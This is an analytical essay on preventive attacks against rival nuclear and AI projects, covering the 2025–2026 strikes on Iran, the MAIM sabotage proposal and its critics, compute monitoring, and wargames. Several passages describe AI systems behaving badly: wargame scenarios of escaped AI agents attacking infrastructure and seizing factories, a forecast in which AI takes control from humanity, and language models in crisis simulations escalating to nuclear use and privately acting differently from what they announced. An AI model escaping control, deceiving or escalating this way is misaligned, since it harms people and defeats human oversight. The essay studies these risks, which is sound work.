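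On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. An analysis from Georgia Tech calls this combination atypical, since states that used both methods had usually done so at different times. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A truce ended the fighting after 12 days.

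An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Eight months after the truce, before it was clear which estimate was right, the attackers began the much larger campaign that led Iran to strike Amazon's data centres. After six months of war, Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and that the fighting was draining American military stocks. Fuhrmann had warned of trouble in the strait more than a decade earlier.

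The attacks did great physical damage, but the world now knows much less about what remains. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Al-Monitor, 13 November 2026) quotes a confidential report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but Iran had told the agency about a new one at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but never got there. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

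According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA cannot establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile. Its director, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik in July that he believed the material was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, but he had no inspectors there to check.

Iran's aims may also have hardened. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports an American assessment that the new supreme leader wants a nuclear warhead for a long-range missile. His father, whom American and Israeli forces killed in February, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The assessment deserves caution because it comes from a government at war with Iran. But Braut-Hegghammer predicted this reaction in 2011, arguing that attacks are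 most likely to backfire against states that can already produce the material for a bomb, because they can rebuild quickly and have a new reason to do so.

It is too early to say the attacks failed. Iran had not tested a bomb by early December 2026, and might have built one by then if nobody had attacked. However, the delay has required repeated use of force, and each round has made it harder to judge whether another is necessary. A state that bombed an AI project could face the same problem within months.

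### Attacking without proof

Uncertainty about Iran's programme is dangerous even if Iran is doing nothing, for reasons Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns*. Earlier theories often treated a shift in power as something that simply happens, for example because one economy grows faster. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in weapons, which a rival can try to deter by threatening war.

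The threat of attack can keep the peace if the rival is sure to notice an investment in weapons. Suppose a state would gain 4 by acquiring a weapon but lose 6 if its rival attacked first. It will invest only if the chance of detection is below 40 per cent. If detection is certain, it doesn't invest and the rival has no reason to attack. When the investment is easy to hide, the state may try to finish the weapon before its rival notices. The rival knows this, so it may attack without proof of a weapons programme.

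Such attacks can easily hit a state that has no nuclear programme. If a hidden programme would do 10 points of damage to the stronger state, and a war certain to stop it would do 3, the stronger state should attack whenever it sees more than a 30 per cent chance that the programme exists. At 40 per cent it will attack, and in 60 out of 100 such cases there will be no programme. If the war had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the programme, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. Better means of attack therefore make mistaken wars more likely, as Debs and Monteiro also conclude.

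Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Spaniel, another political scientist, objects that Saddam had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before the war, so a lack of information cannot explain why the United States fought. If he is right, proof that Iraq had no active programme might not have prevented the war. The commitment problem would have remained, because a government that stops a programme one year can restart it the next.

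AI fits neither of the simple cases. China can see America's largest data centres from space, but it can't see what the chips inside are computing. In this model, transparency keeps the peace only if the threat of attack is credible. A Chinese threat to bomb the data centres is hard to believe, so their visibility hasn't stopped the United States from building them.

### What carries over to an AI race

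States have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear programme when it was about to produce a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer observes that before 2011 they had struck enemies they suspected of starting work on one. Attacks also worked better early, when a programme depended on a single plant. The main exception to this timing, and an important one, is Iran, which was attacked in 2025 when its enriched uranium had brought it close to a bomb.

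An AI runner-up may be unable to act early because it does not yet know which project matters. The wartime attacks on Germany's supply of heavy water, a material for reactors, show the risk of guessing. British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs damaged it the next year, Allied aircraft later bombed it, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. The Allies feared that Germany was ahead in the race for the bomb, but it was not close to building one. Because they were already at war with Germany, a mistaken attack added little to the danger they faced.

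The threat of nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason to expect restraint between the United States and China. Fuhrmann describes three peacetime cases in which people in power wanted to attack the nuclear sites of a state that already had the bomb: Americans who favoured striking the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and Libya against Israel in 1981. None led to an attack, but three cases are very few. Even if each had had a 40 per cent chance of ending in an attack, there would have been about a 22 per cent chance that none did.

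Governments that rejected an air raid sometimes made quieter attacks on their rivals, which a count of bombings leaves out. Soviet spies stole secrets from the American project, and the United States and Israel probably used Stuxnet against Iran some 15 years before they bombed the country.

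## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance

If every government expected its rivals to attack a unilateral bid for dominance, perhaps nobody would make one. This is the hope behind mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed it in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. Root's models also predict mutual sabotage, but in them the two states carry it out, whereas MAIM, if it works, needs only the threat.

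### The ladder from spying to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a rival's AI project as a ladder, with the mildest first:

1. spying on developers' messages, phones and offices;
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, making chips fail more often, or corrupting a training run so that the finished model disappoints;
3. open cyber attacks that delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply;
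4. physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to sabotage by quieter means and hard to protect. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They therefore say that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. The two governments do not need a treaty, but they do need to understand how vulnerable they both are. The likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence but is not meant to last for decades.

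There is little public sign of such a stalemate. American companies are openly trying to automate AI research, and nobody has shown that a foreign state has sabotaged them for it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, asks why there are no threats or sabotage yet, apart from export controls. MIRI has no objection to force in principle, since its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Sabotage may be happening in secret, or governments may not yet believe that superintelligence is near, but in either case the threat hasn't deterred anyone.

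### Why nuclear deterrence is more patient

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, under which a state that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

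Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a project succeeds. This changes what a government should do when its information is poor. If a radar shows what might be a missile, the government can wait, because its submarines can still retaliate an hour later. If spies report what might be the decisive AI project, the government could lose its only chance to respond by waiting. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary from the same month as the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that the result would be a hair-trigger balance, in which governments sabotaged each other too early by acting on bad intelligence.

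The leader also has a reason to hurry. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes a spiral in which a state that thinks it is close to superintelligence expects to be attacked for that reason, so it attacks first. The leader would then be launching a pre-emptive attack to forestall a preventive one.

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say the standards of retaliation do not apply to MAIM, because the threat of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim would never find out who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, but this comparison has become less convincing, since the bombing of Iran resumed five months after the paper appeared.

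Their stronger reply is that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is true, but MAIM is supposed to make the race calmer, so it has to reduce those dangers. To make that possible, rivals would need to see a dangerous project, be able to disable it in time, be willing to do so, agree on which projects justify sabotage, and trust that a state which avoids such projects will be left alone.

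### Seeing a dangerous project

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that the first condition holds. Spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations because it owed so much to better algorithms. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, often at several sites. A state might also spread false reports understating its progress. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise warns against assuming that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a competitor reaches superintelligence.

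A government can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress in AI. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. American officials might then sabotage a harmless project. They might also overlook a powerful new design and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

Outsiders can misjudge even a company that publishes a good deal about itself. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Laboratories normally keep such figures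 secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) explained the next day.

A training run of that size is easy to hide. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 25,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under four months. They would need roughly 35 to 40 megawatts, which many ordinary commercial data centres use, and they would be a tiny share of the AI chips in the United States.

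In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for plans that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of the size of AI models, replied that he had guessed training one family of Claude models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power, but now thinks 25,000 more likely. He is less alarmed than backslashN, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models and the most capable may have needed more computing power.

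If a rival overestimates the computing power that a decisive project needs, it will look only in the largest data centres and may miss a smaller project. Once it learns the truth, it has to watch many more sites. Suppose it had been watching five large training runs, one of which was dangerous. If it now has to watch 50, and still only one is dangerous, the chance that any given run is the right target falls from 20 to 2 per cent.

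Hendrycks and colleagues called computing power the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the two. But that correlation covers a range of computing power in which the largest amount is a million billion times the smallest. It is much less useful for comparing two frontier models when one had three times as much computing power as the other, which is the kind of comparison a rival would have to make in an endgame.

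A rival that judged the leader by its products would make the opposite error and underestimate its lead. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, pointed out that the charts include three unreleased models, and that the one from November is clearly stronger than anything Anthropic has released. Even a rival that knows the products understate the lead has to guess by how much.

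Even a spy who stole the internal measurements might struggle to interpret them. Kaplan's charts show pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. METR estimates that since the start of 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in its models' abilities has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

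Hendrycks and colleagues hope that rivals will open their projects to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is obeying the rules. They say the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand this. MIRI objects that the argument is circular. A threat is credible only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, but it can't tell until the threat has secured the inspections. A state could instead demand inspections by threatening something unrelated to AI, though governments tend to resist blackmail.

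Voluntary disclosure is a gentler way to begin. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This would reassure the Chinese government only if it believed the evaluators.

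### Disabling it in time

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. If a rival took one month to notice the project and two more to prepare an attack, the project would meanwhile have made as much progress as would previously have taken 30 months.

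Hendrycks and Khoja think this leaves enough time, since most forecasts expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI considers a much faster recursion plausible, and thinks that reacting only once AI systems are capable of one means waiting until the last possible moment. Nobody has seen a recursion, so neither side has much evidence.

Even a timely attack might only slow the project. MIRI points out that developers watch their training runs closely and can restore the last good copy after sabotage. If each successful attack destroyed two weeks' work, stopping all progress would take 26 a year, and the developer would learn from each one. MIRI's essay adds that in role-playing exercises the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both carry on more slowly. Its author had not yet seen a game in which even air strikes stopped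 AI development, but admits that the sample is limited.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone. Guarding against sabotage takes money and engineers away from research. If a state ignores repeated warnings, refuses inspections and fortifies its data centres, its rivals learn something about its intentions. But a state might fortify its data centres only because someone had attacked them.

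### Whether the threat is frightening enough

Rehman and colleagues object to the idea that the threat of sabotage would deter a state. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well go ahead.

Suppose a state gains 10 if its project succeeds, loses the 1 it has invested if rivals stop it, and gets nothing if it never tries. The threat of sabotage deters it only if rivals have more than about a 91 per cent chance of stopping it. If rivals would also punish the state after stopping it, so that it lost another 9, any chance above 50 per cent would be enough.

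Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an attempt fail "denial" and a threat to retaliate for it "punishment". MIRI expects that MAIM would need punishment to work, because sabotage alone can't come close to guaranteeing failure and success may bring world dominance. But a government would be least willing to carry out the most severe punishments on the escalation ladder against a country with nuclear weapons. It would be quite willing to carry out covert sabotage, but that deters least.

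A rival may not feel threatened enough to take even small risks. Wildeford criticises MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja say that he and Delaney doubt either country could gain a decisive advantage while the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. Military hackers also need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, since that is already their job.

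It is less certain whether other countries would accept such attacks. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a bid for total power. They expect opinion to shift in its favour, as happened with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear deterrence took many years and several crises to become familiar. Some forecasters expect automated AI researchers in 2027, which would leave less time for opinion to change.

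Covert sabotage has another weakness as a threat, because a leader that mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault receives no warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks on training runs partly because this mistake is easy to make, yet Hendrycks and Khoja want each step on the ladder to communicate growing concern, so that the leader has a chance to back down. To give that warning, the saboteur must reveal that it was responsible, which invites the retaliation that secrecy was meant to avoid.

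### Agreeing where the line lies

A ban on fully automated AI research would probably be hard to enforce, because companies are likely to approach full automation gradually. If AI does 70 per cent of a laboratory's research this year, 80 per cent next spring and 90 per cent by the summer, no single increase looks worth a confrontation. MIRI compares this to salami slicing, in which a state takes territory in pieces too small to justify a war. A model built for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research without anyone intending it, and developers can add abilities after training.

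Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a line has to be exact to deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the power grid. The example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point, but everyone would notice a national blackout at once. A vague line works less well when a state may cross it without knowing and its rivals may find out only months later.

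MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of enough computing power for frontier AI. Factories and very large data centres are easier to see than research. But this line would also hold back useful AI, and Kaplan's disclosure makes a line based on computing power harder to set. Anthropic once described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation. According to IT之家, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026 because the higher one can miss capable models. Many ordinary commercial models would cross a military red line set at 10²⁵.

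Some developers may hold back without being threatened. Kaplan argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because nobody can yet be sure such systems would do what people want. His position is close to the restraint that MAIM is meant to enforce.

### Whether a state that holds back would be safe

A threat works only if the other side can avoid the attack by complying. Under MAIM, a state that holds back has to stay visible and vulnerable, which makes its secrets easier to steal. Arnold notes that a rival spying on a laboratory to check its progress could also take its secrets. A leading state could therefore comply and still lose its lead.

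Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers, and to build large sites far from cities in case deterrence fails. Both precautions are sensible, but the same chips can switch from serving customers to training a new model within a day. MIRI adds that neither government seems content with second place. A state would halt its project only if it believed that its rival would halt too and would not use the pause to overtake it.

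### A harmless training run that looks decisive

Suppose an American company begins training a larger version of its commercial model. The run will not decide the AI race, but Chinese analysts see the site's electricity use jump, intercept messages that call the model "the big one", and notice that several researchers have stopped publishing. They estimate a 30 per cent chance that this is the decisive run.

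Suppose a decisive American success would be a loss of 100 to China, and has a 30% chance of happening if China waits. Covert sabotage would bring China a loss of 5 and work half the time. An air strike would bring a loss of 40, mainly because of retaliation, and work nine times in ten. China's expected loss is then 30 if it waits, 0.5 × 30 + 5 = 20 if it uses sabotage, and 0.1 × 30 + 40 = 43 if it strikes.

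Without MAIM, China has no agreed way to raise its concern, so it chooses sabotage. The company notices odd failures and finds the intruders some weeks later. The American government can't tell whether this is a warning or the start of a larger attack, so it moves the project to a guarded military site and cuts its links to the outside world. China sees the move as evidence of a bid for dominance, and its suspicion rises to 60 per cent. The move also lowers the chance that sabotage would work to one in five.

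Under MAIM with inspections, China first asks to see the site. The company expects to lose 3 by exposing its secrets and 5 by refusing, since refusal would bring sabotage with an even chance of causing a loss of 10. It therefore agrees. Suppose inspectors clear 95 per cent of harmless runs and wrongly clear 10 per cent of decisive ones. After they clear this run, China's estimate of the chance that it is decisive falls to about 4 per cent.

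| China's choice | Expected loss at first | After sabotage and hardening | After a successful inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 60 | 4 |
| Covert sabotage | 20 | 53 | 7 |
| Air strike | 43 | 46 | 40 |

Without MAIM, China's least bad option is an air strike on a project that was never dangerous. If inspections are available, China waits and the company finishes its model. This better outcome depends on inspections that do not yet exist, and on how much they would reveal. If the company expected to lose 8 by admitting inspectors, it would refuse, and China would probably take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

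**Under MAIM without inspections**, the version Hendrycks and colleagues say is already in force, China first sabotages the run, just as it would without MAIM, but the American response differs. If both governments had accepted beforehand that covert sabotage was a limited warning, Washington might offer to explain the project instead of hiding it. Neither government has publicly set out an escalation ladder of this kind, so for now the Americans would have to guess whether the sabotage was meant as a limited warning.

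In this example, following the advice to build up a larger arsenal of cyber attacks as a substitute for bombing would prevent some air strikes when suspicion is high, but cause attacks on mostly harmless projects when it is low. If China had no means of covert sabotage, it would bomb the site only if its suspicion rose above 44 per cent. At 30 per cent it would wait, and the harmless run would end without incident. With covert sabotage available, China does not prefer bombing until its suspicion passes 87 per cent, but it begins to sabotage at 10 per cent.

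Making sabotage more acceptable further lowers the level of suspicion at which China would attack. If new norms meant that China lost 2 rather than 5 by committing sabotage, it would attack at any suspicion above 4 per cent. Its suspicion after the inspection was 4.3 per cent, so it would have a slight reason to sabotage even a project that the inspectors had cleared. The company would then have gained nothing by letting them in.

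## How far other exercises agree

The outcome of that example depends on numbers that no real government would have. Exercises are another way to study such decisions, because the players have to choose without those numbers. If sudden late crises occurred only in Intelligence Rising, its rules would be the most likely cause. That explanation would be weaker if such crises also occurred in exercises with different designers and players and no way to win.

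RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of the disruption that advanced AI might cause, in a series called Day After AGI. Three of the scenarios account for 16 of the runs. The AI Futures Project has its own tabletop exercise, and Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*.

| Exercise | Runs | Roles | Opening situation |
|---|---|---|---|
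| Two Moonshots (RAND) | 6 | Senior American officials | China begins a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within 12 months |
| Cyber Surprise (RAND) | 6 | Senior American officials | China suddenly gains an advantage in AI and cyber power |
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 4 | Senior American officials | A huge cyber attack of unknown origin leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 by April 2025 | Governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves | AI is starting to take over AI research |

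### What American players advised after a surprise

A Day After exercise lasts two hours. Ten to 16 people play the officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator leads the discussion as national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis and they recommend a response. In a second turn, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the players' advice cannot change what happens in the second. Nobody plays China. All 16 runs contained a crisis because RAND scripted one, so the runs don't show how common such crises would be.

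Two Moonshots comes closest to the endgame of a race. As Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe it in *Infinite Potential*, American intelligence first tells the players about the Chinese programme. In the second turn, a leading American company asks the government for help after passing a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players are now advising the leader in the race and must work out whether the lead is real.

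The players disagreed about what to do because they expected different things from AGI. Those who expected a large advantage for whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but destabilize the military relationship with China. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity than about falling behind were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

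Burdette and Demelash's analysis of preventive attack supports the same conclusion. The players in each run had heard the same briefing, so the beliefs that divided them were largely ones they already held. But a government can counter China's progress without force, for example by tightening export controls. The exercise is therefore better evidence for the reasoning that might lead to an attack than for a prediction that one would happen.

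Cyber Surprise reverses the positions, with the United States as the side that has fallen behind. It also starts with one side ahead in cyber power, whereas in Intelligence Rising such a lead arose from the players' own choices. The six runs of Cyber Surprise therefore can't confirm that a real bloc would specialise in cyber power.

### When nobody knows who attacked

Robot Insurgency, an exercise in another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), examines how officials respond to an attack before they know its source. In the scenario, someone has hacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players said that if China was responsible, this was an act of war, and the United States would need to respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan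 Strait. But if an AI agent had escaped human control, they said, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The players thought it would be very difficult to do both. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and begun to take over factories. In all four runs, they then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. A government that had spent the week mobilising around Taiwan would have had to ask China for help just after threatening it.

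Uncertainty about further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive responses. Suppose mobilising against China when a rogue AI is to blame would do 50 points of damage, and failing to mobilise when China is to blame would do 30. Officials should mobilise only if they are more than 62.5 per cent sure that China is to blame. If they fear a second Chinese attack, failing to mobilise might do 75 points of damage instead of 30. The threshold then falls to 40 per cent, so they might mobilise even if they think China is probably innocent.

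The players found measures that made sense no matter who was behind the attack, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. These measures give investigators time, but a rival could still misread some of them. If a country suddenly hardens its military communications after an attack, for example, a rival might think it is preparing to launch its own.

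Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former American officials, 11 of them in the last run, and 33 were analysts. Some of the former officials had held the senior posts they played, so their advice is better evidence about how Washington might respond than anything in Intelligence Rising, but it is hardly evidence about Beijing.

### Breakwater, and a test of hidden cyber weaknesses

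Breakwater, a two-player game that RAND reported on in April 2026, deals directly with preventive attack. The players can react to each other, which the advisers in a Day After exercise can't do with China. The game's subject also makes attacks more likely, because players have the option in mind from the start, while a real government might never seriously consider it. A game like this is most useful for comparing conditions, for instance whether players attack more often when power shifts quickly. The raw number of attacks would be much weaker evidence of how governments behave.

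*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) placed 580 players in a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. It varied whether a team knew of a cyber weakness in its own nuclear command system and whether it had a way into the enemy's. Teams that feared for their own systems were not immediately inclined to use nuclear weapons first, though the weakness led some to let subordinates or machines launch weapons without further orders. Teams with a way into the enemy's systems posed the greater danger, because overconfidence in that access encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

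This is some of the best evidence from any game on how hidden cyber power affects a crisis, because the researchers changed one thing at a time and had many players. It suggests that the side with the advantage may be more dangerous than the side that fears it, which fits Burdette and Demelash's warning about a state with a monopoly on AGI. However, the players who feared for their systems did not expect a rival to gain permanent control over them within months. A runner-up in an AI race might expect that, and so be less patient than these players were.

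The result seems to conflict with Robot Insurgency, in which uncertainty made players more aggressive. This could be because, in Robot Insurgency, somebody had already killed Americans on US soil, and most of the responses the players discussed stopped far short of nuclear war.

### The AI Futures exercise and a cautious China

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the two governments and the AI companies act against each other, and players also take the role of the AI systems. The exercise starts when AI is about to automate AI research, so the players are in or near an endgame from the first turn and have no quiet years in which to build or erode trust.

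Even so, some participants have described games in which China acted cautiously. This counts against the claim that a runner-up will predictably attack, and it is what Mueller would expect of a country that thinks it can copy the leader's work. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from individual players' accounts of a few games, and China may have acted cautiously only because the person playing it was cautious. The AI players may also affect the outcome, because the two governments may come to see an AI system that can pursue its own goals as a common enemy, as the advisers did in the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

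*AI 2027* is a written forecast in which China steals the weights of the leading American model early in 2027. The United States retaliates with cyber attacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has isolated its systems. Both countries move military forces near Taiwan, and American officials draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres but don't carry them out in either of the two endings. In the worse ending, humanity loses control to AI systems without a major war between the two countries.

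Theft, sabotage and mobilisation also follow one another in some games of Intelligence Rising. But Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting again many times until they found the result plausible. They chose both sides' moves, so no independent player could surprise them by refusing to retaliate. The story should therefore be treated as an informed opinion. They added a second, more hopeful ending after finishing the first, so having one of each doesn't imply that half of all races would end well.

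The exercise and the story also depend on each other. Early sessions helped shape the story, and later sessions start partway through it. If the writers are wrong about how quickly AI will automate research, for example, the same mistake will affect both.

### Language models as national leaders

Human players are expensive and get tired, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. An early and influential study was Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that most of them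 occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons, although peaceful actions were more common. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models in 2025.

Such results depended heavily on the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used the same game and substantially reduced escalation with two simple interventions, without changing the models.

Later work uses more capable models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced what it intended to do. It then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which could differ from the one it had announced.

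Counting both sides of every game, 32 of the 42 leaders used tactical nuclear weapons and three reached all-out nuclear war. Two of those three did so only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

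GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. Claude escalated about equally far in both. GPT-5.2's behaviour looks like a last-turn effect of the kind that could explain late attacks in Intelligence Rising. Payne acknowledges that the evidence can't settle this, because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and a scenario about a government's survival might prompt desperate measures even without a deadline.

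In every game that matched a rising power against a declining one, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of the commitment problem would predict. But the scenario had told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so that player did not arrive at the argument independently.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a much calmer result when AI players chose their own aims. In its game, two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute entered a crisis, and the players described their moves freely. They avoided war, even when one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They began to use nuclear weapons after League and Dawson instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

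League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether the aims or the freedom to invent moves explains the difference from Payne's games. But the result adds to the suspicion that Intelligence Rising's win conditions caused some of its attacks.

### Why models are a poor guide to governments

A model learns about war largely from what people have written. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, blame escalation on training text that covers coercion and deterrence theory far more than how crises calm down. The same text includes the work of Fearon, Schelling and Jervis. When a model reasons as these writers say leaders do, it may only be repeating them, so its behaviour can't independently confirm their theories.

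Real leaders also do things that Payne's models never did. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962 in exchange for concessions, some of them secret. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found that the officials and officers who played American wargames during the Cold War were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Unlike real leaders, models have no cities to lose and no colleagues to talk them out of an idea. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026).

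The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. The share of answers that favoured threatening or using nuclear weapons in a crisis ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

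That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give the same answer all five times on about 44 per cent of questions. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times out of five on about 84 per cent of questions, and the models did so on only 67 per cent. Their answers to some questions were therefore much less stable than the average suggests, so a researcher who runs a simulation once may be reporting a nearly random result.

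Changing only the name of the country also changed the models' choices. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This might reflect a sensible judgement about a weak state or a stereotype from the training text, and the results don't show which. A model that plays China in an AI race could have the same problem, in which case its choices would reflect what people have written about China more than what its government would do.

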